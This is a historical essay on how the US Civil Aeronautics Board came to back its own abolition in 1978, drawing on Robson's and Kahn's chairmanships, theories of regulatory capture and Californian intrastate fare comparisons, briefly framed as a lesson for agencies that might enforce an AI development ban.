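# How the US Civil Aeronautics Board Came to Support Its Own Abolition, and Whether an Agency Enforcing an AI Ban Could Do the Same

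## What the Board controlled and why its own abolition was unexpected

The Civil Aeronautics Board (the Board, or CAB) was the independent federal agency that regulated the business of US air travel. Under powers dating from 1938, it decided which airlines could carry passengers between states and which cities each could serve, and it controlled their fares. With the support of the Board's own leaders, Congress passed a law in 1978 that phased out most of these powers, and the agency closed at the start of 1985. Regulators seldom help to close themselves, and by the mid-1970s most economists who studied regulation held theories that predicted they would not. The case is relevant to current proposals for a national or international body to enforce a ban on developing some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), because anyone designing one has to ask whether its officials would ever agree that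 the ban had served its purpose.

### Routes, fares and mergers

Congress set up a five-member Civil Aeronautics Authority in the *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), and a 1940 reorganisation renamed it the Civil Aeronautics Board. The President appointed members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than three members could come from one party, and none could own stock in an aviation business.

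The Board's main power was to decide which airlines could fly which routes between states. To serve a route, an airline needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" for it. The Board had to issue one if it found that the applicant was fit, willing and able to run the service and that the public convenience and necessity required it, and otherwise had to refuse. The second test gave the Board its discretion. An applicant with good aircraft and sound finances could still fail if the members thought the route already had enough service. Airlines on the route could file protests, and every application went to a public hearing.

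Senator Pat McCarran, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, explained the idea using the route from Chicago to Salt Lake City, which United already flew. The new agency would let in a second airline if there was enough traffic to support it. Otherwise it would refuse, because letting the second airline in would cause both to fail and leave the public without service.

A certificate listed the endpoints of the route and any stops between them, and it could include conditions. For example, the Board might let an airline fly from A to C by way of B but not nonstop. Ordinary certificates had no expiry date. The Board could alter or suspend one if the public convenience required, but could revoke it only if the holder had committed an intentional violation and then ignored an order to comply. To drop a service, an airline had to apply, go through a hearing, and persuade the Board that withdrawal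 was in the public interest.

Airlines had to file their fares with the Board, give thirty days' notice of any change, and charge exactly the filed amount. The Board could suspend a fare or prescribe a different one. In practice it made all the airlines on a route charge the same fare, within a national structure based largely on distance. John Robson, who chaired the Board from 1975 to 1977, wrote in the magazine *Regulation* (1998) that it typically set fares for short trips artificially low, so that flying could compete with trains and cars, and made up the difference with higher fares for long-distance passengers. Robson is proud of having started deregulation, so he is not a neutral source, but the pattern he describes is not in dispute.

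Airlines also needed the Board's consent to merge or share directors, and they had to file their agreements with one another for its approval. In 1970 it reviewed more than a thousand such agreements, many of them routine. Under section 414 of the 1958 Act, approval relieved the parties of legal restraints that would otherwise have applied, including the antitrust laws. Finally, the Board set the pay for carrying mail and used that power to subsidise airlines that served routes with little traffic. A dozen carriers still received subsidies in 1978.

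When the U.S. Congress created a new agency for aviation safety in the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958*, it kept the Board and carried over the rules on certificates almost word for word.

Both Acts barred the Board from using a certificate to restrict an airline's schedules, equipment, accommodations or facilities, and this gap in its powers had large effects. An airline with permission to fly a route could choose its aircraft and fly as often as it liked, although the Board generally expected a minimum service, often two flights a day. Accounts sometimes get this wrong. For example, Gregory Navasarkian writes in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*, a post for the Law Library of Congress, that the Board specified flight frequencies between cities, which the statutes did not allow.

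Airlines that could not undercut each other on price could still compete by adding flights. The law professor Michael Levine argued in *Revisionism Revised* (1981) that this led to more frequent flights and easier access to seats than an open market would have, which mostly benefited business travellers, while occasional travellers paid for it in higher fares. In 1977, paying passengers filled an average of about 55 per cent of seats.

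### The same airlines for forty years

Federal officials routinely decided which airlines could serve which towns, as early rulings show. The Civil Aeronautics Journal (1940) reported that in March of that year regulators allowed Northwest Airlines to fly between the Twin Cities and Duluth but refused other routes in Wisconsin, Minnesota and Michigan. They also allowed Continental Airlines to add some stops to its route from Denver to El Paso.

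Continental's later experience became the best-known case against the Board. In the late 1960s the airline asked to fly between Denver and San Diego. Robson says the Board took eight years to grant permission, while Navasarkian says Continental sued the Board after eight years of obstruction. Both accounts can be true if the lawsuit helped to produce the permission. Robson offers the case as an example of the process at its worst, so it should not be treated as typical. Still, Continental was an established airline that had held a certificate since 1939 and was asking for one more route.

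Much of the delay came from procedure. According to Robson, the Board held long hearings on nearly every request about routes or prices, often with predictable outcomes. The staff then struggled to write an order that plausibly justified a position the members had reached for other reasons, such as precedent or politics. Members and airline executives also spent time on matters as small as whether the employees of two affiliated airlines could wear similar uniforms.

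The 1938 Act favoured existing airlines over newcomers. Under its grandfather clause, an airline that could prove it had flown continuously from 14 May 1938 until the Act took effect was entitled to a certificate for its existing routes, unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient. Twenty-three airlines applied under the clause between 1939 and 1941, and the regulators turned down three, including Condor Air Lines, a small Californian operator with interrupted service and weak finances. Sixteen of the successful applicants kept flying and became known as the trunk carriers. By 1978 mergers had cut their number to ten.

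No airline joined them on equal terms until shortly before deregulation. This is more certain than the number of applications the Board refused, since counts differ depending on the starting year and what counts as an application. One tally reaches nearly a hundred petitions for new service between 1938 and the mid-1970s, which is best read as an order of magnitude.

The Board did admit other kinds of airline. After the Second World War it certificated a group of "local service carriers" to connect small cities, and tried at first to keep them from competing with the trunks. Later it let some of them onto trunk routes, largely to reduce the subsidy it paid them. Even in 1978, the largest local service carrier, Allegheny, earned less ($567 million) than the smallest trunk carrier, National ($636 million). The Board chose to exempt small aircraft. It had no legal authority over intrastate carriers,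 which flew within a single state, and their lower fares later became evidence against it.

### Two readings of 1938

The reason Congress built this system is disputed, and the answer affects how surprising its end seems. The airlines had formed a trade association that lobbied for regulation, and Robson recalls one executive telling Congress in 1938 that the industry needed protection from "destructive competition". The statute used similar language, directing the regulators to prevent "unfair or destructive competitive practices" and to allow competition "to the extent necessary" for a sound air system. On a cynical reading, the government ran a cartel for the airlines at their request.

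Levine proposed a kinder reading, that Congress meant to serve the public and made a mistake. In the Depression, Congress and the public distrusted open markets. Airlines were failing or losing money while new firms kept trying to enter, and legislators thought this was wasteful and would ruin the pioneers and stunt a new technology. They believed that an expert agency could secure the benefits of competition without the bankruptcies. McCarran told the Senate that the bill would not freeze any airline in place or create a monopoly. The next forty years showed that he was wrong, though he may have been sincere. Levine admitted that he had earlier tried, with little success, to fit the legislative history to the cynical reading.

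Government offices usually protect their own power, and there were signs of this before the Act passed. Time's *Civil Aeronautics Authority* reported that earlier bills to centralise aviation had made little headway, and that both the Post Office and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Air Commerce stood to lose political ground if centralisation succeeded.

### What the theories predicted

Until the 1950s most scholars assumed that regulators existed to correct market failures and did so tolerably well. Studies of particular industries then found prices too high or too low, innovation held back, and established firms sheltered from rivals. In 1976 the economist Roger Noll described the older "public interest" theories as "no longer widely shared". In his article, Levine surveys the theories that replaced them to see whether any could explain the airline case.

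Levine traces the new theories' shared starting point to Anthony Downs, whose 1957 book treated politicians and officials as people pursuing their own ends, much as firms pursue profit. Officials need supporters, but supporting them takes time and money, and the people willing to do it are those with a great deal at stake in one policy. A route closed to competitors may be worth millions to the airline that holds it but cost each passenger only a few dollars a trip, so the airline hires lawyers while passengers do nothing.

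George Stigler argued in 1971 that firms persuade legislators to create agencies whose rules keep rivals out or prices up, because such rules give them rents, or profits above the competitive level. Under an older theory, capture, Congress may found an agency with good intentions, but the agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Noll had quoted an anonymous regulator who described a man leaving Indianapolis for Washington after a round of farewell banquets. Nobody there has heard of him, and the only people who appreciate him are a charming, well-informed group who work for the industry. The 1938 Act's rules on party balance and stock ownership offered no protection against this kind of influence.

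If Stigler or the capture theorists are right, an agency whose mandate comes under attack will echo the industry, warning of chaos and defending its controls for as long as the regulated firms want them. If the firms stopped wanting protection, the agency would presumably be free to stop providing it. But Levine held that the airlines strenuously resisted deregulation, so on this theory the Board should have defended its controls.

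Sam Peltzman's 1976 extension gives an agency more freedom to shift benefits between producers and groups of consumers as demand and technology change. The agency does this to maximise its own political support, even at the expense of efficiency. Under attack, it might approve deep discounts to calm angry passengers and later allow fare increases to calm the airlines. But it should never give up the power to set fares, because it uses that power to win support. The theory therefore fits a Board that approved cheaper tickets, but not one that asked Congress to take away its fare-setting power.

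William Niskanen argued in 1971 that agencies maximise the resources under their control. If he is right, officials whose mandate is in question will defend their budget and staff, and will look for a new function if an existing one looks doomed, whether the industry supports or opposes them.

The "iron triangle" theory adds the legislature, describing an alliance between an agency, the members of Congress who oversee it, and the firms or towns that benefit from its decisions. Morris Fiorina and Noll explained why the alliance holds. Legislators win votes by helping constituents through the bureaucracy, because even people who dislike the programme are grateful for the help. Officials answer legislators' inquiries because they want the programme to continue. Legislators and officials therefore both gain from complicated, discretionary rules, and Fiorina and Noll predicted that legislators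 would make programmes more elaborate than their purpose required. On this account, a town worried about losing its flights would write to its representative, who would write to the Board, and a reform bill would die in committee or end up adding procedures.

None of these theories predicts that an agency will campaign for its own closure, and Levine thought most of them could accommodate it only with extreme difficulty. He argued that they cannot explain it by saying the Board happened to have unusual members in those years, because they hold that the political pressures that shape an agency's decisions also select the people who run it. His objection is strong against the theories as their advocates stated them, but weaker against a looser version in which those pressures usually prevail. Levine himself conceded that theories of regulation are hard to state in a form that evidence could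 refute.

In April 1976 the Board announced unanimously that it supported deregulation. According to Robson, it was the first US regulatory agency to acknowledge basic defects in the system it ran. Later chairmen took reform further, and under them the Board actively promoted a date for its own end. President Carter signed the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* on 24 October. The Act was meant to create an air system that relied on "competitive market forces", and it set a timetable for removing the Board's powers and then the Board itself, which ceased work on 31 December 1984. The Board spent its last years arguing for its own abolition, over the airlines' objections by Levine's account. Theorists expected it to side with its industry, keep its bargaining power, protect its budget and rely on its friends in Congress for protection.

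## The case that the Board's chairmen were decisive

The simplest explanation for the Board's change of policy is that new people took charge. Between 1975 and October 1978, Congress left the Board's authority over passenger routes and fares much as it had been since 1938. In those years the Board let airlines offer deep discounts, relaxed its limits on charter flights, told Congress that its own controls did harm, and began granting routes to every qualified airline that applied. John Robson, a lawyer, and then Alfred Kahn, a Cornell University economist who became chairman in June 1977, led the Board through nearly all of these changes. By the end of 1977, travellers had been buying the new discount tickets for months. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* reports that a Senate committee had by then spent eighteen sessions rewriting a reform bill, on which the full Senate had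 yet to vote.

### One law, opposite policies

The Board's policy varied so much from one chairman to the next that the statute cannot have settled it. In *Over and Out*, a history for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the journalist Peter Samuel describes an agency that for thirty years avoided controversy by quietly looking after the established airlines and allowing just enough new service to keep complaints down. Around 1970 the airlines got into trouble because they had ordered too many of the new wide-body jets, which arrived during a recession. The chairman, Secor Browne, stopped even holding hearings on applications for new routes, and the Board encouraged competing airlines to agree to cut flights.

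Robert Timm, who succeeded Browne, tried to make the halt on new routes permanent. He approved large fare increases and proposed tighter restrictions on charters, which competed with the scheduled airlines. In August 1974 the *Washington Star* reported that he had taken an expenses-paid trip to the Bahamas with executives of several airlines and an aircraft manufacturer. Congress and the press denounced him as corrupt, and in 1975 President Ford gave the chairmanship to Robson.

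Timm fits the capture theory well. Yet in April 1976, less than two years after the Bahamas story, the Board unanimously supported ending its controls, even though it still worked under the same statute and regulated the same airlines. The change could therefore be credited to individuals, although Timm complicates that explanation. Samuel gives him some credit for unintentionally helping deregulation, because his favours to the airlines did so much to discredit the system he was defending.

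### Robson and the Pulsifer report

In the spring of 1975, soon after becoming chairman, Robson proposed an experiment in which new and existing airlines could start or stop service on a few selected routes without the Board's approval. The Board never ran the experiment in that form, but Robson broke sharply with Timm by wanting to see what would happen if the Board stopped choosing competitors.

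Robson found that some of the staff had lost faith in the system before he came. A Hoover Institution essay, drawing on Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's book *The Politics of Deregulation*, describes how this happened to J. Michael Roach, a lawyer who worked at the Board from 1967 to 1974. His superiors told him only the name of the airline that was getting a route and assigned him to write the Board's reasons. Roach made up the reasons, and the members issued them without changing a word. Nobody had taken a bribe. As far as he could see, the members were sharing out the routes and it was this airline's turn. He compared the effect on him to St. Paul's conversion on the road to Damascus.

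One man's recollection of one case is weak evidence alone, but Robson, who sat at the opposite end of the process, separately gave a matching account. He described staff struggling to justify decisions that the members had reached for other reasons, and in his 1998 article in Regulation he compared the Board's courtroom procedure to a Hollywood set.

Roy Pulsifer, assistant director of the bureau that handled route applications, was the most important dissenter still on the staff. He was trained as a lawyer but had read the economic literature on airlines closely, and he kept a picture of the free-market economist Milton Friedman on his desk. Samuel reports that Timm, in one of his last acts as chairman, set up a task force under Pulsifer to consider "without preconception or prejudice" whether deregulation or the existing system would serve consumers and the industry better. The Hoover essay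 places the study under Robson and doesn't mention Timm. Samuel's dates reconcile the two accounts, since the group worked for four months under Timm and two under Robson.

So the study that started the Board's conversion began under Timm, the chairman least likely to want it. He was under attack at the time, and a frank self-examination may have looked like an easy way to answer his critics. The Board also let Pulsifer choose his four colleagues. He picked as his deputy Lucile Keyes, an economist who had been criticising the controls on airline entry since 1949. With those two in charge, the group's conclusion must have been easy to predict.

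The group argued in its July 1975 report that nothing about the costs of air travel or the demand for it justified controls on entry, exit and fares. Governments usually regulate prices this way when one supplier can serve a whole market more cheaply than several could, as with water pipes, and the group did not think this was true of airlines. It found that the controls raised costs and fares, made airlines slow to respond to changing demand, and left passengers with too few choices of price and quality. It recommended that Congress phase the controls out over three to five years.

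This went further than President Ford was prepared to go. A White House memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Airline Regulatory Reform* folder summarises the bill he approved that October. It would have let airlines vary their fares within set limits and lifted the restrictions in existing certificates within five years. Only after that would it have allowed "a limited amount of entry into new markets". Three months earlier, Pulsifer's group had wanted to end all controls on entry and fares by about the time the President's bill would have begun to allow new competition. The Board's staff would hardly have gone so much further than the White House if the Board had simply been following it.

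Robson did not publish his own view immediately. After leaving the Board, he explained that he had planned to build momentum among the staff and "to attack the other board members from within". He had a larger group of staff review the Pulsifer report and asked a committee of the Board's bureau directors to make its own assessment of regulation. Both groups largely agreed with Pulsifer. The Board members therefore heard the case for deregulation from their own senior officials, whom they could not dismiss as professors who knew nothing about airlines, and all five endorsed it.

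Robson attributed the five votes to persuasion, pressure from the professional staff, loyalty to the chairman, fear of political retribution, and institutional pride, since some members wanted the Board to lead again. He added that some members believed Congress and the airlines would never let deregulation happen, whatever the Board recommended. Because these members did not expect to lose any power, the unanimous endorsement is weaker evidence than it seems that regulators will give power up.

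The announcement still had a large political effect. The U.S. Senate's *Regulatory reform in air transportation* (1976) records the aviation subcommittee's hearings that April on three reform bills. The subcommittee's chairman, Howard Cannon, had dismissed deregulation as ivory-tower theorising and had relied on the Board as his source of common sense. According to Samuel, witnesses said Cannon's jaw dropped when Robson announced the Board's position, and from then on he supported reform. The Hoover essay says Cannon was neutral at first and came round gradually. Samuel's account probably exaggerates how quickly Cannon moved, but after April 1976 Cannon could no longer cite an expert agency against the reformers.

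### What Robson could change, and what he could not

Robson debated airline competition in 1977 with Senator Edward Kennedy and three airline presidents. In the transcript, *Competition in the Airlines*, by Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, he explains why he and the Board had come to blame the law itself. He argued that when two airlines had a route to themselves, neither had a reason to cut prices first, so they competed with more flights and better meals. He thought this was why jets, which transformed the economics of flying around 1960, had barely lowered normal fares. The airlines had spent the savings on extra flights.

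Some prices fell while Robson was chairman. The Board could allow a discount simply by leaving an airline's filing alone. American Airlines introduced a "super-saver" fare 45 per cent below the normal one, though with conditions attached. Kennedy joked that passengers had to wear a green tie and fly back three weeks from the following Sunday. The Board also relaxed its rules on charters and, at the end of Robson's term, admitted Freddie Laker's Skytrain, a cheap transatlantic service.

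The airlines took these changes as evidence that the law did not need to change. Albert Casey, the president of American, pointed out that his company had cut the fare by 45 per cent without any new regulation. Edwin Colodny of Allegheny said there was basically nothing wrong with the statute and that the problem lay in how the Board had administered it. His argument is close to the theory that the chairmen were decisive, and he used it to oppose reform, since Congress has no need to dismantle the system if good appointments can fix it. But a President can also make bad appointments, and Timm was a recent example.

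The Board also believed it had no power to grant some requests. Testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *To Broaden the Power of the Civil Aeronautics Board to Grant Relief* (1976) describes how Federal Express flew parcels to Memphis, sorted them there and flew them out again, using aircraft small enough to be exempt from certificates. In about four years it had grown to serve over 75 airports with some 2,000 employees. It had to send more than one small aircraft a night to the larger cities, and it wanted to send a single larger one instead. In December 1975, with Robson as chairman, the Board refused, partly on the ground that court decisions did not let it exempt large aircraft. Federal Express could have applied for a certificate, but that meant the usual hearings and delays.

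A congressman had proposed a bill to give the Board that power. John Barnum, the Deputy Secretary of Transportation, agreed that Federal Express should be allowed its larger aircraft but opposed the bill because it would leave the decision to the Board. He said the present members might grant the exemption but later members might refuse one to another carrier. He wanted Congress to reform air cargo regulation as a whole.

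The Board could be restrictive even where its powers were clear. Southwest Airlines, then flying only within Texas, asked to serve fourteen routes from Midway Airport in Chicago. Its president, Lamar Muse, who had a commercial interest in the outcome, complained at the 1977 forum that the Board had cut the application to the six largest markets before holding a hearing. The Board had endorsed deregulation more than a year earlier.

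### Kahn's sixteen months

When Kahn arrived, the Board had already favoured reform for over a year and the first discounts were on sale. He sped up reform and was willing to use the Board's existing powers much more boldly. Popular accounts nevertheless usually give him the main credit. The economist John Howard Brown, for instance, writes that Kahn's appointment led to a milestone in the history of deregulation.

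A chairman had one vote in five, so Kahn needed at least two colleagues to carry a contested decision. President Carter soon gave him one by appointing the economist Elizabeth Bailey. At Bell Laboratories she had worked with William Baumol on ideas that grew into the theory of contestable markets, which holds that a company with no rivals may still have to keep its prices down if others could easily enter the market. The chairman also ran the staff, and Kahn could make changes there without a vote. He made Darius Gaskins his chief economist and brought Roach back as his chief assistant. He also combined the separate offices for routes and fares into a single bureau, so that officials considering a new airline for a route would also have to consider its fares. By August 1978, according to hearings of the U.S. Senate (1978), the Board's international bureau was headed by Donald Farmer, apparently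 the Justice Department antitrust official who had questioned Casey at the forum a year earlier.

Six months before his death, Kahn described his time at the Board in an interview with Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations. Her article in Regulation (2011) is openly a tribute, and he was recalling events from more than thirty years before. Still, he claimed less foresight than his admirers usually give him. When Dudley asked about his strategy, he said he had not had one, and that he looked for something irrational and worked on it.

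Kahn began with the rules on "bumping". Airlines sold more tickets than they had seats because some passengers never turned up, and when too many came, some were left behind. He wanted airlines to be able to compensate the passengers they bumped. If an airline offers money to anyone willing to take a later flight, the people who mind waiting least will accept.

Kahn then moved to fares. By his figures, paying passengers had filled only 51.3 per cent of seats over the decade before 1976. Flying an empty seat costs almost as much as flying a full one, so an airline gains by selling a cheap ticket to someone who would otherwise have stayed at home. Kahn, who had written a widely used textbook on regulation, wanted fares to reflect this marginal cost, the cost of serving one more passenger. Business travellers may buy the cheap tickets too, so airlines attach conditions such as booking well ahead.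 Robson's Board had already allowed some of these discounts, and Kahn approved more, including the very cheap "peanuts" fares.

Opponents said it was discriminatory for people on the same aircraft to pay different prices. Kahn replied that a fare open to anyone who called did not discriminate against anybody. He asked an audience from the Department of Transportation whether beef producers should have to charge the same price per pound for filet mignon and suet.

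While it approved discounts one at a time, the Board still had to rule on every filing. The next step was a fare zone, a range within which an airline could change its fares without the risk that the Board would suspend them. The reform bill that Kennedy described in 1977 would have let airlines cut fares by 35 to 55 per cent, and raise them by 5 to 10 per cent, without approval. In the late summer of 1978 the Board adopted its own zone through a policy statement. The Act that followed in October set a zone from 50 per cent below a standard fare to 5 per cent above it. The zone allowed larger cuts than increases because the reformers mainly wanted fares to fall, and until new airlines could enter a route, little but the upper limit would stop the airline already there from charging more.

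Permissive entry dealt with that problem. In an old-style route case, the Board chose a winner if it decided the traffic could support another carrier. It tended to favour smaller and weaker airlines, so United, the largest, hardly ever won. The winner received a certificate that obliged it to serve the route, and the losers got nothing.

Under permissive entry, the Board stopped trying to predict whether a route needed another airline. It treated competition as in the public interest unless someone showed otherwise, and asked mainly whether each applicant was fit to fly. Every airline that passed got a certificate but did not have to use it. This removed most of the reason to fight over routes, since one airline could get a certificate without another losing out. Certificates also lost most of their value as a barrier to competitors. Even if no new airline started flying, the airline already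 on the route knew that several others could at short notice, which is the situation Bailey's theory describes.

The Midway case, which the Board decided in the summer of 1978, tested Kahn's commitment to competition. The small airlines hoping to fly from the airport asked for two years without further competition while they established themselves. Kahn was sympathetic and considered granting the request, but he turned it down after consulting his staff, who opposed it. Congress had been persuaded in 1938 by the same argument, that pioneers deserve protection while they grow.

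When financial analysts in New York asked Kahn which airlines would do best, he said that if he knew the most efficient arrangement, he would go on regulating. He told Dudley that he had not set out to deregulate fares completely, but he came to believe that going slowly made things worse and that the Board could not manage the process. Many in the industry were unimpressed. In Time's *Flying the Crowded Skies*, one airline's financial officer calls him "an intellectual giant and a commercial idiot".

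### Levine's argument

Michael Levine built a theoretical argument on this record in a 1981 article. Kahn had brought him to the Board in 1978 to run the new bureau for routes and fares, so he had seen part of this history himself and had reason to think well of his colleagues.

Levine asked whether officials seeking power, or legislators seeking votes, would have done what the Board and Congress did. The Board gave up the discretion that allowed it to do favours, and backed a law that shrank and then abolished it. Occasional travellers gained most, but they were a large, scattered group that could hardly reward anyone. Business travellers may have lost something, because the old fares had paid for their frequent flights.

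He also argued that the change in support for small towns fits the theories badly. Under the old system, profits from busy routes were supposed to pay for flights on quiet ones, and nobody could see how much this cost. The 1978 Act replaced this with an explicit subsidy, under which the Board had to identify each service it supported and the cost to the taxpayer. An agency that wanted to please the towns without troubling the public would have kept the cost hidden. Opening routes to all airlines fits the theories equally badly, since nobody knew in advance which airlines would do well, and this made it difficult to sell the change as a favour.

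Levine also considered a theory that regulation survives because it provides work for lawyers. Aviation lawyers opposed deregulation, as the theory predicts, but they lost. He thought the theory could hold only if the lawyers preferred a single spectacular fight to an endless series of modest ones.

An obvious objection is that Kahn was not a normal regulator, because he had a professorship to go back to and so had little to lose if the Board was abolished. Levine answered that Robson and Marvin Cohen, Kahn's successor, had both been practising lawyers without tenure. The record of Cohen's confirmation hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Nomination-Civil Aeronautics Board* (1978), shows that he came from a law firm in Tucson, Arizona. The common picture of economists taking over the Board is therefore only partly right. It fits Kahn, Bailey and Gaskins, but the Board endorsed deregulation before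 any of them arrived, under a lawyer and after a study led by another lawyer.

Levine is more convincing against the particular theories he discusses than against self-interest in general. He lists prestige, along with power and tenure, among the things officials are supposed to want, and reform offered plenty of prestige. Robson, explaining why he took the job, said that in terms of personal reward you don't often get the chance to change things significantly. Kahn told Dudley that being a pioneer was exciting, and called himself a ham. Neither stayed long enough to care much about the Board's future budget. Robson left after two years and was soon an executive at the drug company G. D. Searle. Kahn left after sixteen months to become Carter's adviser on inflation. A chairman who leaves that soon keeps the reputation he gained from reform, while his successors have to run the shrinking agency.

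The career staff are better evidence for Levine, because most of them had no such exit. He says they were sceptical at first but came to support reform. Their risk may have been smaller than it looks. When Kahn resigned, Carter assured them in *Civil Aeronautics Board Letter on the Resignation of Alfred E. Kahn* that abolishing the Board would not end their jobs, since the government would still need much of the work. But he gave that assurance after the Act had passed, so it cannot explain why they had supported reform two or three years earlier.

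Levine's evidence about the members is weaker. He writes that they were willing to have their own power reduced for the public's benefit, but Robson, who had to collect their votes in 1976, thought some of them expected nothing to come of the recommendation.

Even if Levine is right about motives, the chairmen may not have been decisive. In his account, scholars showed that regulation worked badly, and this led to the appointment of regulators ready to act on those findings. On that account, the chairmen carried out a change that had begun with the scholars' work.

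### Two converts

Neither chairman arrived with a plan. Robson said he did not have very many views on airline policy when he was appointed. He had discussed several posts with the Ford administration and reasoned that, with no money for new programmes, an official could do most where an issue was already under discussion, and airline deregulation had "already surfaced". Samuel calls him deregulation-minded when Ford appointed him, but also says he became a strong believer only after a couple of months in the job. Robson's own recollection fits the second description better.

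Kahn had to be persuaded to join the Board. He doubted that airlines could compete without ruining one another, worried about the fuel that cheap travel would burn, and saw some merit in making busy routes subsidize quiet ones. He had testified at Kennedy's 1975 hearings without calling for deregulation.

Robson and Kahn were very different men, and both changed their minds at the Board, which suggests that seeing it up close mattered. But that cannot have been enough, because Browne and Timm had also chaired the Board and drawn the opposite conclusion, as had their predecessors for more than thirty years. Robson and Kahn also had the Pulsifer report, a group of staff who believed in it, and presidents who had picked them with reform in mind and kept pressing for it. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Jimmy Carter (1977-1981)*, Carter had noticed during his campaign that his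 flights were expensive and half empty. Some months after Kahn took over, Carter urged the Board to loosen its rules on charters in *Letter to the Chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board*.

Kahn's attempt to avoid the job gives some idea of how much depended on him. He wanted to run the Federal Communications Commission instead, and he suggested trading places with Charles Ferris, Carter's choice for that post, arguing that Ferris could not know less about airlines than Kahn did. If Carter had agreed, Ferris would have inherited an agency that had already endorsed deregulation, with discount fares on sale and a staff that wanted to go further. He would probably have continued in the same direction, but he might not have reached permissive entry within about a year.

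If either chairman was indispensable, it was more likely Robson than Kahn, although Kahn became known as the father of airline deregulation. When Robson arrived, the Board had never publicly doubted its own system, and Kahn thought the Ford administration could not have passed a reform bill on its own. Someone had to persuade five members, including long-standing supporters of regulation, to recommend giving up their powers. Robson did this by having their own staff make the case and by letting the doubters believe that nothing would come of it.

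## The case that outside economic evidence was decisive

The staff members who turned the Board towards reform in 1975 had been reading economists. Roy Pulsifer knew the research on airlines before he led the staff study, and he chose Lucile Keyes, who had written some of it, for his group. If the change began with the scholars, as Levine thought, Robson and Kahn acted on a conclusion that others had reached years earlier. The research was stronger than what most regulators face, because federal law left a few airlines outside the Board's control and economists could see what those airlines charged.

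### Airlines the Board could not regulate

When a government sets every price in an industry, nobody can observe what the prices would have been otherwise. The Board did not control every US air fare. The federal rules on certificates covered only interstate, overseas and foreign flights, so intrastate carriers did not file their fares with the Board. In most states airlines could make little use of this freedom, because they needed large cities far enough apart to make flying worthwhile and a state government that did not simply copy federal policy. California met both conditions, and later Texas did too. Federal safety officials certified these airlines' aircraft, pilots and mechanics just as they did other airlines', so lax safety rules cannot explain the low fares.

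According to Jefferson's master's paper, *The Advantages of Free Market Conditions over Economic Regulation* (1974), an intrastate carrier introduced a $9.99 coach fare on the 340-mile route between Los Angeles and San Francisco in 1949. Others followed the same year, including Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA), which became the largest of them. The trunk carriers United and Western started coach services on the route in 1950. PSA still charged $9.99 in 1958, when the trunks charged $13.50. In 1962 and 1963 a new group of airlines cut fares again after buying aircraft that the first jets had displaced, and the trunks had to respond.

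California's Public Utilities Commission had legal power over these airlines' fares. In April 1951, for example, it allowed one carrier to charge more on the Los Angeles to San Francisco route, according to a court case published by FindLaw. Jefferson writes that the commission rarely used this power before 1965 and did not restrict entry. In September 1965, according to *An Evaluation of Intrastate Airline Regulation in California*, the state also gave it control over entry, exit, routes and service. It is therefore imprecise to call the Californian airlines "unregulated" before that change, and wrong to call them that afterwards.

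### What the economists measured

Keyes had argued in 1949 that the limits on airline entry were a mistake. In 1962 the Harvard economist Richard Caves looked for a natural monopoly in air travel, found none, and called for "relatively free competition". Both argued from the structure of the industry, so an official could dismiss their arguments as theory.

Levine's 1965 article in the *Yale Law Journal* was harder to dismiss because it dealt with ticket prices. According to the Hoover Institution essay, he found that fares within California were about half those on interstate routes of similar length.

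A later pair of fares shows how such a figure is calculated. Levine's *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, a lecture published in the spring of 1976, reported that an in-state ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco had cost $22.50 that January. The Board's fare for the same flight, which applied to tickets bought outside California, was $44. The $21.50 gap makes the in-state ticket 49 per cent cheaper if it is divided by the Board's fare, or the Board's ticket 96 per cent more expensive if it is divided by the in-state fare. Estimates in this literature often look further apart than they are because authors differ in which fare they divide by.

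Over 340 miles, the two fares work out at 6.6 and 12.9 cents a mile. Levine also quoted a fare of $51 from Boston to Washington, which is 12.8 cents a mile over the 399 miles Senator Kennedy later used for that route. Passengers on airlines the Board regulated therefore paid about the same rate on both coasts, but only Californians had a cheaper choice. Kennedy made the same point in 1977 with newer fares of $32 for the 456-mile flight from San Diego to San Francisco and $56 from Boston to Washington.

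Comparing fares per mile is misleading if the distances differ much, because every flight has fixed costs on the ground, which make short trips cost more per mile. Jefferson compared the Californian rate of 4.85 cents a mile with about 12.7 cents for New York to Boston and New York to Washington. His figures imply that those routes were only about 190 and 205 miles long, so some of the difference is due to distance rather than the Board.

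William Jordan of York University in Toronto published a book on the Californian airlines in 1970. He drew on it in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (1975) to argue that the Board had allowed fares as much as 50 to 100 per cent above their unregulated level. The regulated airlines often earned poor profits despite these fares, and he concluded that regulation had raised their costs about as much as their fares.

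Over the twelve years from 1954, the Californian airlines filled an average of 71.2 per cent of their seats, against 59.1 per cent for the trunks' coach services. They usually fitted 5 to 10 per cent more seats than the trunks into the same type of aircraft, even when both versions were all coach. They also flew old aircraft bought from the trunks. In 1965, PSA produced 1.27 million seat-miles per employee (a seat-mile is one seat flown one mile), while the trunks together averaged 603,000.

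Jordan made a rough estimate of what the aircraft alone cost. In 1974 the regulated airlines owned planes that had cost $12.25 billion. If each lasted 14 years, replacing them would cost $875 million a year. If the airlines filled a quarter more of their seats, they could carry the same passengers with $9.8 billion worth of planes. If each plane also lasted a quarter longer, the yearly cost would fall to $560 million. The saving of $315 million came to $1.90 per passenger, a small part of a gap like Levine's. But fuller planes also mean fewer flights, which reduces spending on crews, fuel, maintenance and landing fees.

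Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, explained how such costs could keep rising. An efficient airline that is not allowed to cut its fare uses its advantage to offer more flights and roomier seating. A weaker rival has to match it, which raises the rival's cost per passenger. The rival asks the Board for a higher fare, and the Board agrees because it wants to keep the rival solvent. The higher fare lets the efficient airline add still more flights. The cycle stops only when another increase would reduce revenue. The trunks reported filling 53 per cent of their seats in the year to August 1975. Using the number of seats he thought an open market would have produced, Levine recalculated the figure as 39 per cent.

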